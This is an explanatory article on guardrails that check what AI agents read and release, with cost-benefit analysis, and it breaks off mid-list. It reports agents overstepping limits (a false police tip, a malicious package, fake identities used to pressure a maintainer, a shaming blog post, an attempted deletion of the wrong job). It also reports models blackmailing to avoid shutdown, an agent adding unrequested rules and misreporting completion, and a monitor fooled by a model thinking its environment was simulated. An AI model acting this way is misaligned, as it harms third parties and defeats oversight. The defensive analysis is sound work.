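# Guardrails that check what AI agents read and release before it becomes irreversible

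## What an AI agent reads and releases, and where a check can stand

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls other programs and acts on what they return. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text for the person who asked, an agent can also run commands, change files, send email and publish pages, and some of these effects cannot be undone. A guardrail is a check outside the agent's own reasoning that can stop, change or delay what the agent reads, does or writes.

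A small research institute might have an agent that reads staff mail and web pages, edits the institute's files, cancels jobs (long computations) on a server shared with other groups, and posts to the institute's public website. The files are under version control, which means that a program, usually Git, keeps earlier versions that people can go back to. Depending on the mistake the agent made, the staff would have anywhere from days to no time at all to step in.

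### The agent loop

Suppose a researcher tells the agent to cancel a job and put a note on the website that the figures will be late. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains what happens after such a request in Codex, a coding agent from the AI company OpenAI. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes nearly the same cycle for Claude Code, a competing product. For the researcher's request it would go like this:

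1. The harness, which is the software around the model, combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The result is the prompt, the full text that the model receives.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request to run a command, send a message, edit a file or use another program. Here it requests a list of the jobs on the server.
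3. The harness carries out the tool call. The model itself never touches the server, so the harness can run an action check before it does anything.
4. The harness adds the result, in this case the job list, to the prompt and queries the model again. An input screen can examine the result before the harness adds it.
5. The cycle repeats. The model requests the cancellation of one job, then an edit to the note, then the posting.
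6. The model returns text without a tool call, for example a report that the job is gone and the note is up. The loop ends and the harness shows the text to the researcher. An output filter can examine the text before anyone reads it.

A simple question may need one or two rounds, while a larger task can take dozens of tool calls, and Bolin mentions hundreds. Bolin also notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes, not its closing message. The same is true of the institute's agent, so a filter on the closing message alone would run after the agent had cancelled the job and published the note.

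### Three places for a check

An input screen is a guardrail that checks what the agent reads before the text reaches the model. It is useful because strangers write much of that text, and an email or web page can contain prompt injection, which is text that tries to redirect the agent from the user's task. The model receives this text in the same prompt as the user's request, so the screen has to finish before the harness adds the text to the prompt. If the screen misses an injection, the operator can still stop any resulting tool call.

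An action check is a guardrail that examines a proposed tool call before its effects are final. An output filter is a guardrail that examines text before a reader outside the system can see it. Terms vary, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey by Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), counts checks on tool calls among "output guardrails". Both can apply when the institute's agent posts a note, with the action check determining whether the agent may post at all and the output filter examining the wording.

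Action checks and output filters both have to come before the release point, the moment after which the agent's operator can no longer stop an output from having its effect. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system that holds back an agent's effects until the system has validated the whole task. The paper uses a similar idea, saying that an effect "commits" when it becomes durable or visible from outside and the software can no longer undo it automatically. A file change commits when the system moves it from a scratch copy into the real workspace, and a message commits when the system sends it. The release point can come somewhat later, because a person can sometimes undo by hand what the software cannot.

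The release of text begins when a reader can see the first words. Models produce text piece by piece, and many applications display it as it arrives. In these applications, a filter that checks only the complete answer acts too late unless the harness holds the text back.

Chen and colleagues sort existing defenses into five stages: before the model plans, at the tool call, during execution, just before release, and after the effect. Checks at the early stages can prevent damage, but they run before anyone knows what the agent will produce. Later checks have more evidence but may come too late to act on it. They give the example of an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarizes them, and prepares a message to the team's chat channel. Each step is ordinary, and the leak becomes apparent only to someone who traces the message back to the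 logs.

An approval can also go out of date. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) study agents that restart jobs, delete files and change access rights. They note that what an agent read while planning may no longer be true when its action takes effect. At the institute, a job that was idle when the check approved its cancellation may have started writing its results a minute later.

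### From chat filters to checks on tool calls

The early toolkits screened chat. In *NeMo Guardrails*, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) presented an open-source NVIDIA toolkit that lets developers write rules, or "rails", for a conversation. Its moderation rails use a language model to check the user's message and then the reply, which reaches the user only if both pass. With GPT-3.5, the two rails raised the share of harmful requests blocked from 93% to close to 99%, and they also blocked 2% of helpful requests. Two months later, in *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) released a Meta model that labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. They built it because existing moderation tools did not distinguish the user's text from the AI's or let developers change the policy. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) reviewed this first generation of tools. As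 models gained tools, developers added checks on tool calls, and the survey by Kim and colleagues lists a range of guardrails that validate tool use and whole sequences of actions.

Current products support checks in all three places. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Guardrails and human review* describes input guardrails, output guardrails, tool guardrails that run around a single tool call, and human approval before sensitive actions. It advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, because input and output guardrails do not run at every point of a workflow.

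When a check runs matters as much as where it stands. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a page about the JavaScript version of the same software, an input guardrail runs in parallel with the agent by default. This keeps the delay small, but the agent may already have run tools when the guardrail trips. That hardly matters for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, but for the institute's agent it could mean that the job is already gone. Developers can set the guardrail to finish before the model starts, and they should do so if the agent has tools whose actions can't be undone.

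### Where the release point lies for each activity

Reading mail from the institute's own server releases nothing, but fetching a web page can, because the request itself carries information. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can induce an agent to load an address that contains private data, and then read that data in the website's logs. Loading an embedded image can leak data in the same way. The release point is the moment the request leaves, before the agent reads the page. An input screen on the page's content would come too late to prevent this leak, so the address needs an action check.

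Edits under version control leave the most time for a check. If the agent spoils a file, staff can restore an earlier version if someone saved one, but an agent that discards unsaved changes may destroy the only copy. The agent releases a file's contents when it pushes them to a repository that others can copy. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that rewriting the history afterwards does not remove the data from other people's copies of the repository (clones and forks). A later edit can easily correct a wrong figure in a pushed file, but it can't make an exposed password secret again.

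Cancelling a job leaves almost no time to reconsider. According to the manual of Slurm, a program that schedules jobs on shared servers, the cancel command wakes any paused steps, signals them to terminate, waits for a period set in the server's configuration, and then kills whatever is still running. The wait lets the job clean up after itself but doesn't let the operator call off the cancellation, so the release point is when the command is sent. The researcher can restart the job but may lose days of computation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a close call from the company's incident log. A user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else, and tried to delete it.

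A post to the public site is released when the site makes it available to visitors. The staff can delete it a minute later, but they cannot recall copies that readers or search engines have taken. An agent may also publish without being asked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An action check blocked the attempt. The institute could gain time by staging its posts, which means keeping them in a holding area until they pass a check.

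### Who decides, and what happens next

A fixed rule, a model or a person can make the decision in a check. A fixed rule is fast and gives the same answer every time, but it covers only the cases its writer anticipated. Anthropic's documentation of hooks, which are pieces of code that run at set points of the loop, includes a hook that denies edits to files named ".env", where developers often keep passwords. The hook looks for the name after a forward slash, so the same edit goes through on Windows, where paths use backslashes.

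A model can take context into account. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and judges whether the user authorized the action. If a user's request mentions "my job", no simple rule could settle which job that is, or whether the request covers the job the agent picked. The model can be wrong too, and each judgment takes time and costs money.

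People often know best what they meant, but they are slow and get tired. Kim and colleagues warn that frequent prompts lead people to approve risky actions blindly. In August 2026 Anthropic made the model the default decider for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. In practice, fixed rules allow read-only actions, the model decides on most of the rest, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

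Besides allowing an action, a check can respond in several ways:

- Block. The harness usually returns the refusal to the model as the result of the tool call, and the agent tries another way or reports that it could not go on. OpenAI's tool guardrails can also stop the whole run.
- Warn. Claude Code adds a warning to the prompt when a web page looks like prompt injection. OpenAI's link check can warn the user before an unverified address opens.
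- Rewrite. A hook can change the path in a tool call so that the agent writes to a test folder, or a filter can remove a password from a text.
- Hold for approval. The run pauses, the application stores its state, and the agent continues from the same point once a person has decided.

Developers also have to choose whether to block an action when the check gives no answer, which is called failing closed. If a hook that should run before a tool call takes too long, Claude Code blocks the call. If the hook crashes, the call moves on to the normal permission steps unless the developer has set the hook to block on failure. This setting is easy to overlook, and a check that lets actions through when it fails offers little protection against irreversible ones.

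### Misses, false blocks, latency and coverage

Suppose that the institute's action check handles 1,000 tool calls in a month, and that someone later goes through all of them and decides which ones the staff had authorized. The counts here are invented:

| | Unauthorized calls | Acceptable calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocks | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Check lets through | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

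The miss rate is the share of harmful or unauthorized items that the check lets through, here 4 out of 20, or 20%. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable items that the check stops, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Engineers usually call these the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate. Because acceptable calls are so much more common than unauthorized ones, 49 of the 65 blocks were mistakes even with a false-block rate of 5%. Staff who look into a block will therefore find nothing wrong about three times out of four.

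Latency is the delay that the check adds. If each check takes half a second and the agent waits for it, checking 1,000 calls adds about eight minutes over the month. The institute would hardly notice that total, but a task with 200 calls would keep a researcher waiting an extra 100 seconds.

Coverage is the share of the agent's possible routes to an effect that pass through a check. If the agent has ten routes and the check is on eight of them, coverage is 80%. The table does not show coverage because it contains only the calls that reached the check. Suppose the agent can also post to the website with a shell command, a line of text that the operating system runs directly, but the check is attached only to the posting tool. If five more unauthorized actions went out that way, the check's miss rate would still be 20%, but 9 of the 25 unauthorized actions, or 36%, would have taken effect.

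## When checking before release is worth its cost

A check adds work to every action and stops some acceptable ones, and most of what an agent does is harmless. The institute could skip checks and repair mistakes afterward, as long as someone finds each mistake while it can still be repaired. Some mistakes can never be repaired, such as publishing a partner's confidential figures. Others are easy to fix at first but get harder to fix by the hour, like a wrong setting that spoils every new result. Meanwhile the agent keeps working, and at one tool call every ten seconds, it makes 2,880 in an eight-hour night when nobody is watching.

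A check before release doesn't depend on anyone noticing the mistake later. The value of this depends on how long people take to notice mistakes, which several incidents from 2026 roughly indicate.

### How long discovery takes

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic found the tip, an invented eyewitness account, in its own test logs 72 days later, on September 28 (Novaknown, *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, 2026). The police knew nothing until Anthropic told them on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

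The tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of misbehavior, and describes the real-world impact of its cases as "minimal". That was partly luck, because if a detective had spent a week on the tip, a correction almost twelve weeks after it arrived would not have recovered that time.

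Discovery was much faster in a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions, across 10 runs, that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organizations. In the worst case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), a follow-up, states that the incident caused no real-world harm.

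The unsanctioned actions began on July 25, and despite its security monitoring, AISI did not find out for about three days. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of July 28, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. By then, later agents had found and used accounts that an earlier one left behind. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

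Sometimes the harm is complete within an hour of release. In another hacking exercise, which Anthropic wrongly believed was cut off from the internet, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic learned of this only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 old test runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. The review found break-ins at three organizations, the earliest from April. The two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed. In a September assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which it had found in August. Each of the runs involved had lasted 10 to 34 hours of active work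 without a human turn.

These incidents all come from tests, some of them deliberately permissive, so the institute can't use them to estimate how often its own agent will do something similar. The discovery times are also biased, because they cover only incidents that somebody eventually discovered.

A case from outside the labs shows that quick discovery isn't always enough. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent. Simon Willison (2026) reports that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written against him. Shambaugh therefore learned of the post almost at once, but it was already public, and the AI Incident Database lists coverage in the technology press. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting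 the code. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment.

It is less clear how far the agent acted alone. A reader of Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), which relayed the story, objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. The case is good evidence that a post can do its damage before anyone responds, but weaker evidence that a guardrail would have helped, since an operator who wants to see what an agent will do has little reason to install one.

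### The cost comparison

The institute can decide whether a check is worth having by comparing the harm it would prevent with its cost. Let *p* be the chance that an output is harmful, *H* the harm in dollars if nobody repairs any of it, and *r* the share of *H* that people can repair after discovering it. Without a check, the expected loss per output is *p*(1 − *r*)*H*. A check with miss rate *m* prevents a share 1 − *m* of this loss.

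In return, the institute pays *c* for every output it checks. It also pays *B*, the cost of a false block, whenever the check stops an acceptable output. If *f* is the false-block rate, this happens with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The check pays when

*p*(1 − *m*)(1 − *r*)*H* > (1 − *p*)*fB* + *c*

Suppose that one output in a thousand is harmful (*p* = 0.001), a false block costs 2 dollars, and a check costs 1 cent. The error rates, *m* = 0.17 and *f* = 0.004, are the ones Anthropic measured for Claude Code's auto mode.

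Checking 1,000 outputs costs $10. The check wrongly blocks about four of them, which adds $8, for a total of $18. On average, one of the 1,000 outputs is harmful, and the check stops it 83% of the time. The check is therefore worth its cost if a harmful output would do more than about $22 ($18 / 0.83) of irrecoverable harm.

The hours that staff spend on a repair count as unrecovered harm, so they lower *r*. Mistakes that staff find too late, or never find, also lower it. If staff discover half of all mistakes in time and can then undo 90% of the damage, *r* is 0.45, not 0.9. The effect of slow discovery is easy to forget when a file or a page looks simple to restore.

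### A file edit and a public post

Suppose the agent spoils a version-controlled file containing 50 dollars' worth of work. A researcher notices and restores the earlier version in a minute, which costs 1 dollar of working time, so *r* is 0.98. The check would cost 1.8 cents per edit and prevent less than a tenth of a cent of expected loss, so it would cost about 22 times what it saves.

Anthropic made the same choice in Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without a check by the model that judges other actions. Anthropic says this avoids slowing down routine coding, and that people can review the edits through version control.

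Now suppose the agent posts a partner's confidential figures on the public site. The institute puts the harm at 5,000 dollars and thinks it could recover a fifth of that by deleting the page quickly and apologizing, which leaves 4,000 dollars. The check again costs 1.8 cents per post and prevents an expected loss of 3.32 dollars, more than 180 times its cost.

The dollar amounts in these two examples are guesses, and so are *p* and *r*, but rough guesses are enough to decide whether to check. Checking posts would be worthwhile even if the harm from a bad post were a hundredth of the estimate, and checking edits would not be worthwhile even if the unrecoverable harm from a bad edit were 20 times the estimate.

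### How the answer moves

The table gives the total harm *H* above which the check is worth running, for different values of *r* and *p*. The other inputs are the same as before.

| Share recoverable (*r*) | 1 in 10,000 harmful | 1 in 1,000 harmful | 1 in 100 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $217 | $22 | $2 |
| 50% | $434 | $43 | $4 |
| 90% | $2,170 | $217 | $22 |
| 99% | $21,700 | $2,170 | $216 |

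The threshold rises about tenfold if harmful outputs become ten times rarer, or if the recoverable share goes from 90% to 99%, which looks like a small change. An operator who is sure that "nearly everything" can be restored should therefore find out how much that is, for example by trying to restore a few old files and timing it.

The chance of harm is usually the hardest number to find. In AISI's exercise, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's July review found unauthorized access in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. These rates differ by a factor of almost 2,000, and neither would be a sensible value of *p* for the institute, because both count whole runs in unusual tests rather than single outputs in ordinary work.

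With the amounts above, checking posts is worthwhile if *p*, the fraction that are harmful, is above about one in 184,000. Checking edits is worthwhile only if *p* is above one in 47. Few people could say whether their agent's true rate is one in 500 or one in 5,000, but at either rate checking is worthwhile for posts but not for edits.

The cost of a false block depends on what happens afterwards. In auto mode, a false block usually leads to a single retry, so 2 dollars is probably too high an estimate. If the block halts an overnight run and a researcher loses a morning's results, 50 dollars may be closer, and the threshold for unrecoverable harm rises from 22 to about 253 dollars. A less accurate check would also raise the threshold, to 132 dollars if false blocks cost 2 dollars each and occur at the 5% rate from the institute's invented month of tool calls.

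*c* should include the cost of waiting. Half a second of a researcher's time, at 60 dollars an hour, costs a little under a cent. This raises the threshold to about 32 dollars if someone waits for each check, but the wait costs almost nothing if the agent works unattended.

Operators can badly underestimate *H* in two ways. The first is to estimate it from the mistakes people remember. Suppose 99 out of 100 harmful posts each do 10 dollars of damage and the last does 100,000. The average is about 1,010 dollars, but someone who has seen only the first few dozen would probably say 10 and conclude that no check is needed. The second is to count only the operator's own losses, which leads to too little checking when other people are at risk. In Philadelphia the people at risk were investigators and a victim's family, and in the matplotlib case it was a volunteer.

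### What a later review can do

Review after the fact has advantages, most of which the comparison above leaves out. The reviewer knows what happened next. When Mythos 5 published its package, a check before release would have had only the package and the steps that led to it. Later reviewers could also see that real systems had run the package and which company's credentials it had taken.

A reviewer can also look at many actions together. Creating an account, offering code to a project, and writing to its maintainer are each ordinary. AISI's staff understood how the actions in their exercise were connected after they had read all the runs. Such connections would be harder to detect with a check that judges one tool call at a time.

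A later review also doesn't interrupt anyone, so it can produce many more false alarms than a live check and still be useful. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or roughly 2%, and Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The false alarms only gave Claude more text to read, whereas a live check that stopped one run in fifty and found so little would be intolerable.

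Finally, reviewers can fix the cause of a problem, which affects all later runs, whereas a block affects one action. AISI is tightening its control of internet access. It is also adding tests to check that its exercises can be solved in the intended way, because in some runs the agent had come to believe that they could not. Anthropic added exercises modeled on its incidents to the tests it runs before releasing a model. It also built part of the test set for auto mode from actions that people had flagged afterwards.

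But later reviews miss things too. Anthropic's first search in July overlooked a set of transcripts that included the January incident. The company also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the whole environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live blocking monitors caught the behavior reliably, and the auto mode classifier would have blocked two of the three main incidents. These results are encouraging for checks before release, though Anthropic ran the tests on incidents it already knew about, and future incidents may look different.

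### Why the two belong together

Even a good check misses some harmful actions that a later review could catch. If the institute's agent takes 1,000 actions a month and one in a thousand is harmful, a check that misses 17% of harmful actions lets one through about every six months. Without a review, the staff may never learn of it and will keep overestimating the check.

The review in turn makes the check less burdensome and more accurate. It supplies real cases for testing, shows which blocks were mistakes, and gives the institute its only reliable estimate of *p*. Faster review also raises *r*, since people can repair more when they find out sooner. That will make a check unnecessary for some activities, but not for a post that thousands of people may read in the first hour.

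In its own testing, Anthropic now checks models' actions both before they run and afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent tests and found several environments with faulty settings that models had used, though none of these cases had compromised an outside system. The classifier can stop a model that tries to use such a fault, and staff can use the monitors' findings to decide which settings to fix.

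### When a check before release is a waste

The clearest case for skipping the check is work that stays inside the institute and that someone will review anyway, such as a draft, a chart for an internal meeting or an edit in a scratch copy. The review matters as much as the work staying inside, because if staff stop reading drafts before sending them out, the drafts are effectively no longer internal.

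A check is also wasted if it can't detect the harm. Suppose the agent copies a wrong figure into a table, and only the researcher who made the measurement could spot the error. A model that reads the table might miss 95% of such errors. With the other inputs unchanged, the check would then be worth its cost only if the unrecoverable harm exceeded about 360 dollars, and for most tables it would be better to send the draft to the researcher.

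Adding another check of the same kind often adds little benefit. After the first check has removed 83% of the harmful outputs, a second with the same error rates is worth its cost only when unrecoverable harm exceeds roughly 130 dollars, assuming the two checks make different mistakes. If the second check runs on the same model with the same instructions, it will probably miss much of what the first one missed.

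Some outputs are very unlikely to do harm. If a program uses a fixed template to post the number of jobs on the server every night, perhaps one post in a million will be harmful. The unrecoverable harm from that post would have to exceed about $21,700 before it was worth spending a cent per post on a model's check and accepting a few false blocks.

Outputs that someone else will review, such as code sent to a project whose maintainers read every contribution, are still worth checking before release. The maintainer in AISI's test did stop the malicious code, but relying on maintainers leaves the checking to strangers who never agreed to do it. A form submitted on a public website may have no reviewer at all.

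Before giving up on a check, the institute should also see whether a fixed rule could do part of the job. A rule that searches a post for the institute's own passwords costs almost nothing to run. If it wrongly blocks one post in 10,000 and catches only half of the harmful ones, it is worth running once the unrecoverable harm exceeds about 40 cents.

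## How guardrails divide the work with content moderation and safety training

Before the institute builds a guardrail, its agent already has some protection. The company that made the model trained it to avoid harm, and the staff can write rules into its instructions. The institute could also check whatever the agent writes with a moderation tool made for social media. These protections do different jobs, and an operator who confuses them may pay for the same job twice and leave another undone.

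### Review before posting and after posting

Content moderation means finding posts that break the law or a website's rules and removing, hiding or labeling them. Some sites, including some newspapers with reader comments, hold each post in a queue until a moderator or a program approves it. Other sites publish posts immediately and take down those that break the rules later, usually because a user reported them or a program flagged them.

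Large platforms mostly review posts after they are published, partly because of volume. If a platform receives 100 million posts a day and a moderator needs ten seconds for each, checking every post once would take about 35,000 people working eight-hour shifts. A program is much cheaper, but even at auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4%, it would hold back about 400,000 acceptable posts a day. Holding posts for review would also spoil the live conversation that people come for.

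The law lets platforms publish posts before reviewing them. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most liability for what users post. In the European Union, a platform generally becomes liable for an illegal post only if it knows about the post and fails to act. Also, most posts are harmless, and many of the harmful ones have few readers in the first hour, so removing them later still prevents much of the harm. In the cost comparison above, *p* is therefore small and *r* is fairly large.

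Platforms do filter at upload when removing the material later would undo little of the harm and the check is easy to run. They compare new images with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images, because each further viewing does irreversible harm. YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with recordings that rights holders have registered. Both programs only have to recognize copies, which they can do quickly and with few mistakes. But they can't recognize abuse images that nobody has cataloged, and a match with a song doesn't show whether the uploader was quoting it lawfully.

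### What carries over to agents

Most of the reasons for reviewing content after release don't apply when the author is the institute's own agent. A platform carries posts between strangers who expect them to appear right away, whereas the institute controls everything between its agent and the outside world, so holding a web post for an extra minute mainly delays its own staff. The agent also takes only 1,000 actions a month, which is few enough to review before release.

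A wrong decision by a guardrail also does less harm than one by a content moderator. When a platform removes an acceptable post, a person loses a chance to be heard, so the EU's Digital Services Act lets users complain to the platform and take the dispute to an outside body. An agent has no comparable interest in speaking, and wrongly blocking its note about server maintenance only delays the note.

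The biggest difference is that much of the harm an agent can do lies in effects, which the wording may not reveal. Suppose the institute's agent proposes this command:

`rm -rf /shared/results   # Making room for everyone, thank you for your patience!`

A shell command can delete a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation, and still include a friendly comment after a #, which the computer ignores. A moderation model learns to recognize categories of harmful text. Llama Guard's original categories were violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm and criminal planning. The command fits none of them and its comment is friendly, so the model would probably label it safe. The same model might flag "kill the orphaned children", an ordinary way to describe stopping leftover programs on a server.

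Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, makes this criticism of Llama Guard, arguing that its verdict on a deletion command will depend on the surrounding text and not on the fact that the deletion is irreversible. Yang does not test this claim, and a newer moderation model that has seen many commands might well recognize this one. But even a model that understood the command perfectly could not tell from the command alone whether running it would do harm. The command is fine if the folder is a scratch copy that the researcher asked the agent to delete, but disastrous if the folder holds the only copy of a partner's data. A check needs information from the server and the researcher's request to distinguish these cases.

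Some content moderation practices do carry over. Searching a post for the institute's own passwords is a form of upload matching. It has the same strengths and likewise misses anything not on the list. Staff also need a way to contest a block, just as users need a way to appeal a removal. Some of what an agent writes can be harmful as text, and a text filter is the right tool for that. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, check for text that helps with making weapons.

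### The objection to prior restraint

Review before publication has a bad reputation in law and political thought. In 1769 the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that freedom of the press means having no "previous restraints" on publication, though authors can still be held responsible for what they publish. US courts remain very reluctant to let the government block publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War.

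The objection to censoring text before publication rests on several practical points. Hardly anyone knows what a censor has stopped, whereas if a text is removed after it appears, people have seen it and can argue about whether the removal was right. Censors also have a reason to block too much, since people blame them for the harmful text they let through and rarely for the harmless text they stop. And a delay can be as bad as a ban, because a comment on a vote is worth little after the vote.

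The US constitutional rule binds governments, not a research institute that checks its own website. When the institute reviews what its own software is about to publish, it acts more like an editor than a censor. But the practical objections apply again when the agent speaks for a user. Suppose a researcher asks the agent to submit a comment to a public consultation criticizing the ministry that funds the institute. If a check stops the comment because it looks risky for the institute, it has stopped a person's speech, and the readers of the consultation will never find out. The objection is stronger if one company's filter checks what millions of people write with an assistant, or if a government requires the filter.

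The institute can meet most of the objection by having the check decide only whether the researcher authorized the submission and whether the text contains passwords or confidential data, without judging the opinion. The researcher should also learn promptly what the check stopped and remain free to submit the comment by hand. The incentive to block too much is harder to remove. Whoever runs a guardrail will hear more about the harm it let through than about the useful work it prevented, unless somebody counts the false blocks.

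### What safety training changes

Safety training is fine-tuning that changes what the model itself tends to do. A model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. The developer then trains it further, either on examples of good responses or by rewarding responses that score well, which is called reinforcement learning. Both methods adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, making some responses more likely and others less likely, whichever tool the model is using. The training also affects what the model does in situations the developer never thought of, though perhaps not in the way the developer wanted.

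A guardrail limits what can take effect without changing these tendencies. Training may be the only protection on a route that no guardrail checks, such as a shell command that posts to the institute's website. A model that has learned not to publish without permission will hold back there too if that training carries over between tools. On the routes it does check, a guardrail can work even if the model has picked up a bad tendency or an attacker has misled it.

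Guardrails and safety training also differ in who can change them. The institute can add a rule to its guardrail in a minute. Only the model's developer, or someone else with access to the weights, can retrain the model, and retraining may alter other behavior.

Training also can't supply facts about a particular workplace. Better training might have made the agent that misread "cancel my job" more likely to ask first, but it couldn't have identified whose job the agent had found. A check can do that by looking up the job's owner.

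### Which training carries over

How widely safety training applies seems to depend heavily on what the training examples contain. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of those models' safety training had consisted of chats without tools. The researchers concluded that this left a gap, and that in unfamiliar scenarios the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AIs that misbehave.

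Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across three fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

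A quite different set of examples did equally well with only 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), one twenty-eighth of the larger dataset. In these chats, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice without using any tools. The model trained on advice also scored best overall on misaligned behavior in a broader automated audit. The quality of the answers mattered most. Before the training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

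Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, few of which resembled the test. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to the ordinary safety chats also made the model improve somewhat faster on the dilemmas, even though it never needed the tools.

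Training a model directly on cases like the test can make its test score a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training examples, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training.

Models may also learn different things from the same examples of good behavior. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behavior before the usual safety training. Two models given identical safety training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first.

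Lindsey (December 2026), writing on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

There is, however, evidence that training can work well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the study included only failures that public benchmarks can already measure. Training may be good at removing a failure that someone has identified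 but much less reliable in a setting that nobody has tested. The institute's combination of a mailbox, a job scheduler and a public website has probably not been tested.

### Rules files are requests

Staff can also give the agent instructions in a rules file, a text file in a project folder, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness adds to the prompt. Unlike training, a rules file leaves the model's weights unchanged, and unlike a guardrail, it can't stop a tool call. The model will usually follow a rule such as "never delete shared results", but if it doesn't, the deletion goes ahead.

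In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested one 278-word rules file with four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. The agents extended small programs for payments, claims, scheduling and access control. Claude Code worked on 20 programs and the others on about 12. They did the work with no file, with the rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri turned off the products' permission prompts to measure the effect of the file alone, and scored the results with hidden tests.

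Three of the agents did about as well with the rules file as without it, but Codex went from passing 99.0% of the hidden tests to passing 67.7%. A rule to implement exactly what the task asked conflicted with a rule to require an idempotency key (a label that lets a server recognize a repeated request) wherever a caller might send the same request twice. Codex added this requirement to parts of the programs where the task had not mentioned it, and the hidden tests failed because they sent no key. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported the task complete when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed, although its own tests had passed. Dhuri had not planned the conflict and concedes that Codex's reading was defensible, since another rule called for the strictest reading when in doubt.

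Three of the agents also faced situations that invited them to cross a line:

- A service refused a request, and the documentation described an old route marked "do not use".
- A job needed a working credential, and a more powerful one lay in a file nearby, along with instructions for a destructive shortcut.
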